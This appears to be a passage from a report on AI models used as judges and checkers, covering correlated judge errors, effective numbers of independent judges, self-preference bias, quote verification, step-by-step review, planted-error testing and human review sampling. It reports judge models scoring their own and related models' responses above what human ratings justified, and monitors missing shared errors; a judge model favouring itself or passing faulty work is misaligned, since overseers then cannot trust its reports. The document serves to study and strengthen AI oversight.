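An obvious response to an unreliable checker is to run it more than once or to add others. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss different errors. Suppose each reading catches 90% of errors, and a person looks at anything that at least one reading flags:

- If three readings miss errors independently, all three miss a given error 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, so together they catch 99.9%.
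- If they all miss the same errors, they still catch 90%.

Real checks fall between these extremes. Suppose every reading misses the same 6% of errors, and each also misses another 4% at random, for a total of 10%. Three readings then catch 94% of errors, and adding more can't noticeably raise that share. In this example, the misses of any two readings have a correlation of about 0.57.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.56 between three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

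effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges it is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than the average judge. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average judge 71%.

Judges from different companies made errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Hossain and colleagues call this mixed panel the most accurate combination they tested, which is true for the safety pairs, but on the first 400 pairs the three frontier judges alone were more accurate (93.3% compared with 91.5%). The researchers recommend a small set of examples with trusted answers, which a developer can use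 to measure the judges' accuracy, find their shared errors and choose a voting method.

These tests measure preferences between responses, not the ability to check a claim against a document. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to that kind of checking, in which the judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same quality.

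The true reliability may be somewhat better than 90.9%. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on and treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Asking the same model again helps even less. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three readings by one judge, which caught 84% of the planted faults, compared with 86% for a single reading. Xu and colleagues took ten readings from each judge and rarely saw an improvement.

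A checker may also favour the model it checks. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from nine judges with human ratings of the same responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own responses, and to those of related models, than the human ratings justified. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low. Using a checker from another family should reduce this favouritism, but it won't remove the errors that all families share.

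### What reduces the errors

**Quoted passages.** A company can require the checker to quote the text behind each verdict, then use software to confirm that the quotation exists. This easily catches invented quotations, but it doesn't prove that a real quotation supports the verdict. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify. A checker also can't prove that something is missing by quoting text. If it reports that the bakery's contract never mentions renewal, someone still has to search the contract for clause 12.

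Mohammadi provides the clearest evidence for checking work step by step. Four types of planted fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, such as a refund made without the required eligibility check. A judge model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same conversations just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean conversations.

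That judge still had the whole record in its context. A checker that saw the record one piece at a time would miss problems such as the dairy allergy, which only appear when one piece is compared with another. Facts that have to stay consistent throughout a record need a separate check.

A company can test a checker by mixing known errors into its work and counting how many it catches. Each planted error needs a matching correct item, because the catch rate alone can be misleading. An 8B judge in Mohammadi's study caught 99% of the faults, but it also flagged every clean conversation. The correct items should include surprising values, since a judge like GPT-4o would pass a test with only ordinary ones.

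Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rate can depend on the records it reads, so a rate measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another. A company that replaces its agent therefore needs to test its judge again.

Telling a judge which source to trust helps, but the right instruction depends on the task. A grader should follow its reference, whereas a judge checking whether a standard is still current should not trust an incomplete record over the documents themselves. Such instructions can backfire. In FutureBench, asking models to verify passages made them accept more false ones. Developers should test any such instruction on surprising but true evidence as well as on false evidence.

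Human review is the most expensive remedy, so it matters which items people see. One option is to have the judge answer each question before it sees the reference, then send a person every case where its answer differs from the reference. In the example with 10,000 answers, this should send reviewers most of the 251 errors on surprising references. The cost would depend on the subject. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o's own answers differed from the true reference on about 10% of the science questions and about 33% of the general-knowledge questions.

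The judge and the reference can agree on a wrong answer, so reviewers also need a random sample of everything the checker passed. If 1% of the passed answers are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers make mistakes too. In the largest batch that Zhang and colleagues studied, the first review raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check confirmed only 85 of them.

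### Checks that current models can already do

The best recent models grade and check well enough for some routine work. GPT-5 graded at least 95% of answers correctly in every version of the swapped-reference test, including the absurd ones. With no record to mislead them, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46 and 43 of the 48 outdated citations by reading the documents, and raised few false alarms about current documents.

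Model graders can also apply detailed criteria consistently. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four frontier models used official marking schemes to grade 23 models' answers to questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. The 23 included at least two of the graders. The graders' rankings were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. That could partly reflect shared errors, but all four also gave near-perfect marks to answers written with access to the marking scheme, so they could recognise a very good answer. Grading one model cost about $4 to $6 per grader.

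In all of these tasks, the judge had to decide whether an answer matched short, complete evidence, as it would when comparing a payment date with clause 4 of a contract. Confirming that a 200-page file never mentions a cancellation fee is a different kind of task, as is deciding which of an agent's many errors caused a failure.

An imperfect checker can also be useful, because the alternative is often no check at all. The company that extracts 1,000 fields from its contracts and gets 43 wrong could use a checker that catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct fields. A person would then review about 78 fields instead of 1,000, and the errors would fall from 43 to 13. Those 13 are more likely than the 30 it caught to involve unusual terms that both models got wrong, so the company should still have someone read the clauses where a mistake would be expensive.
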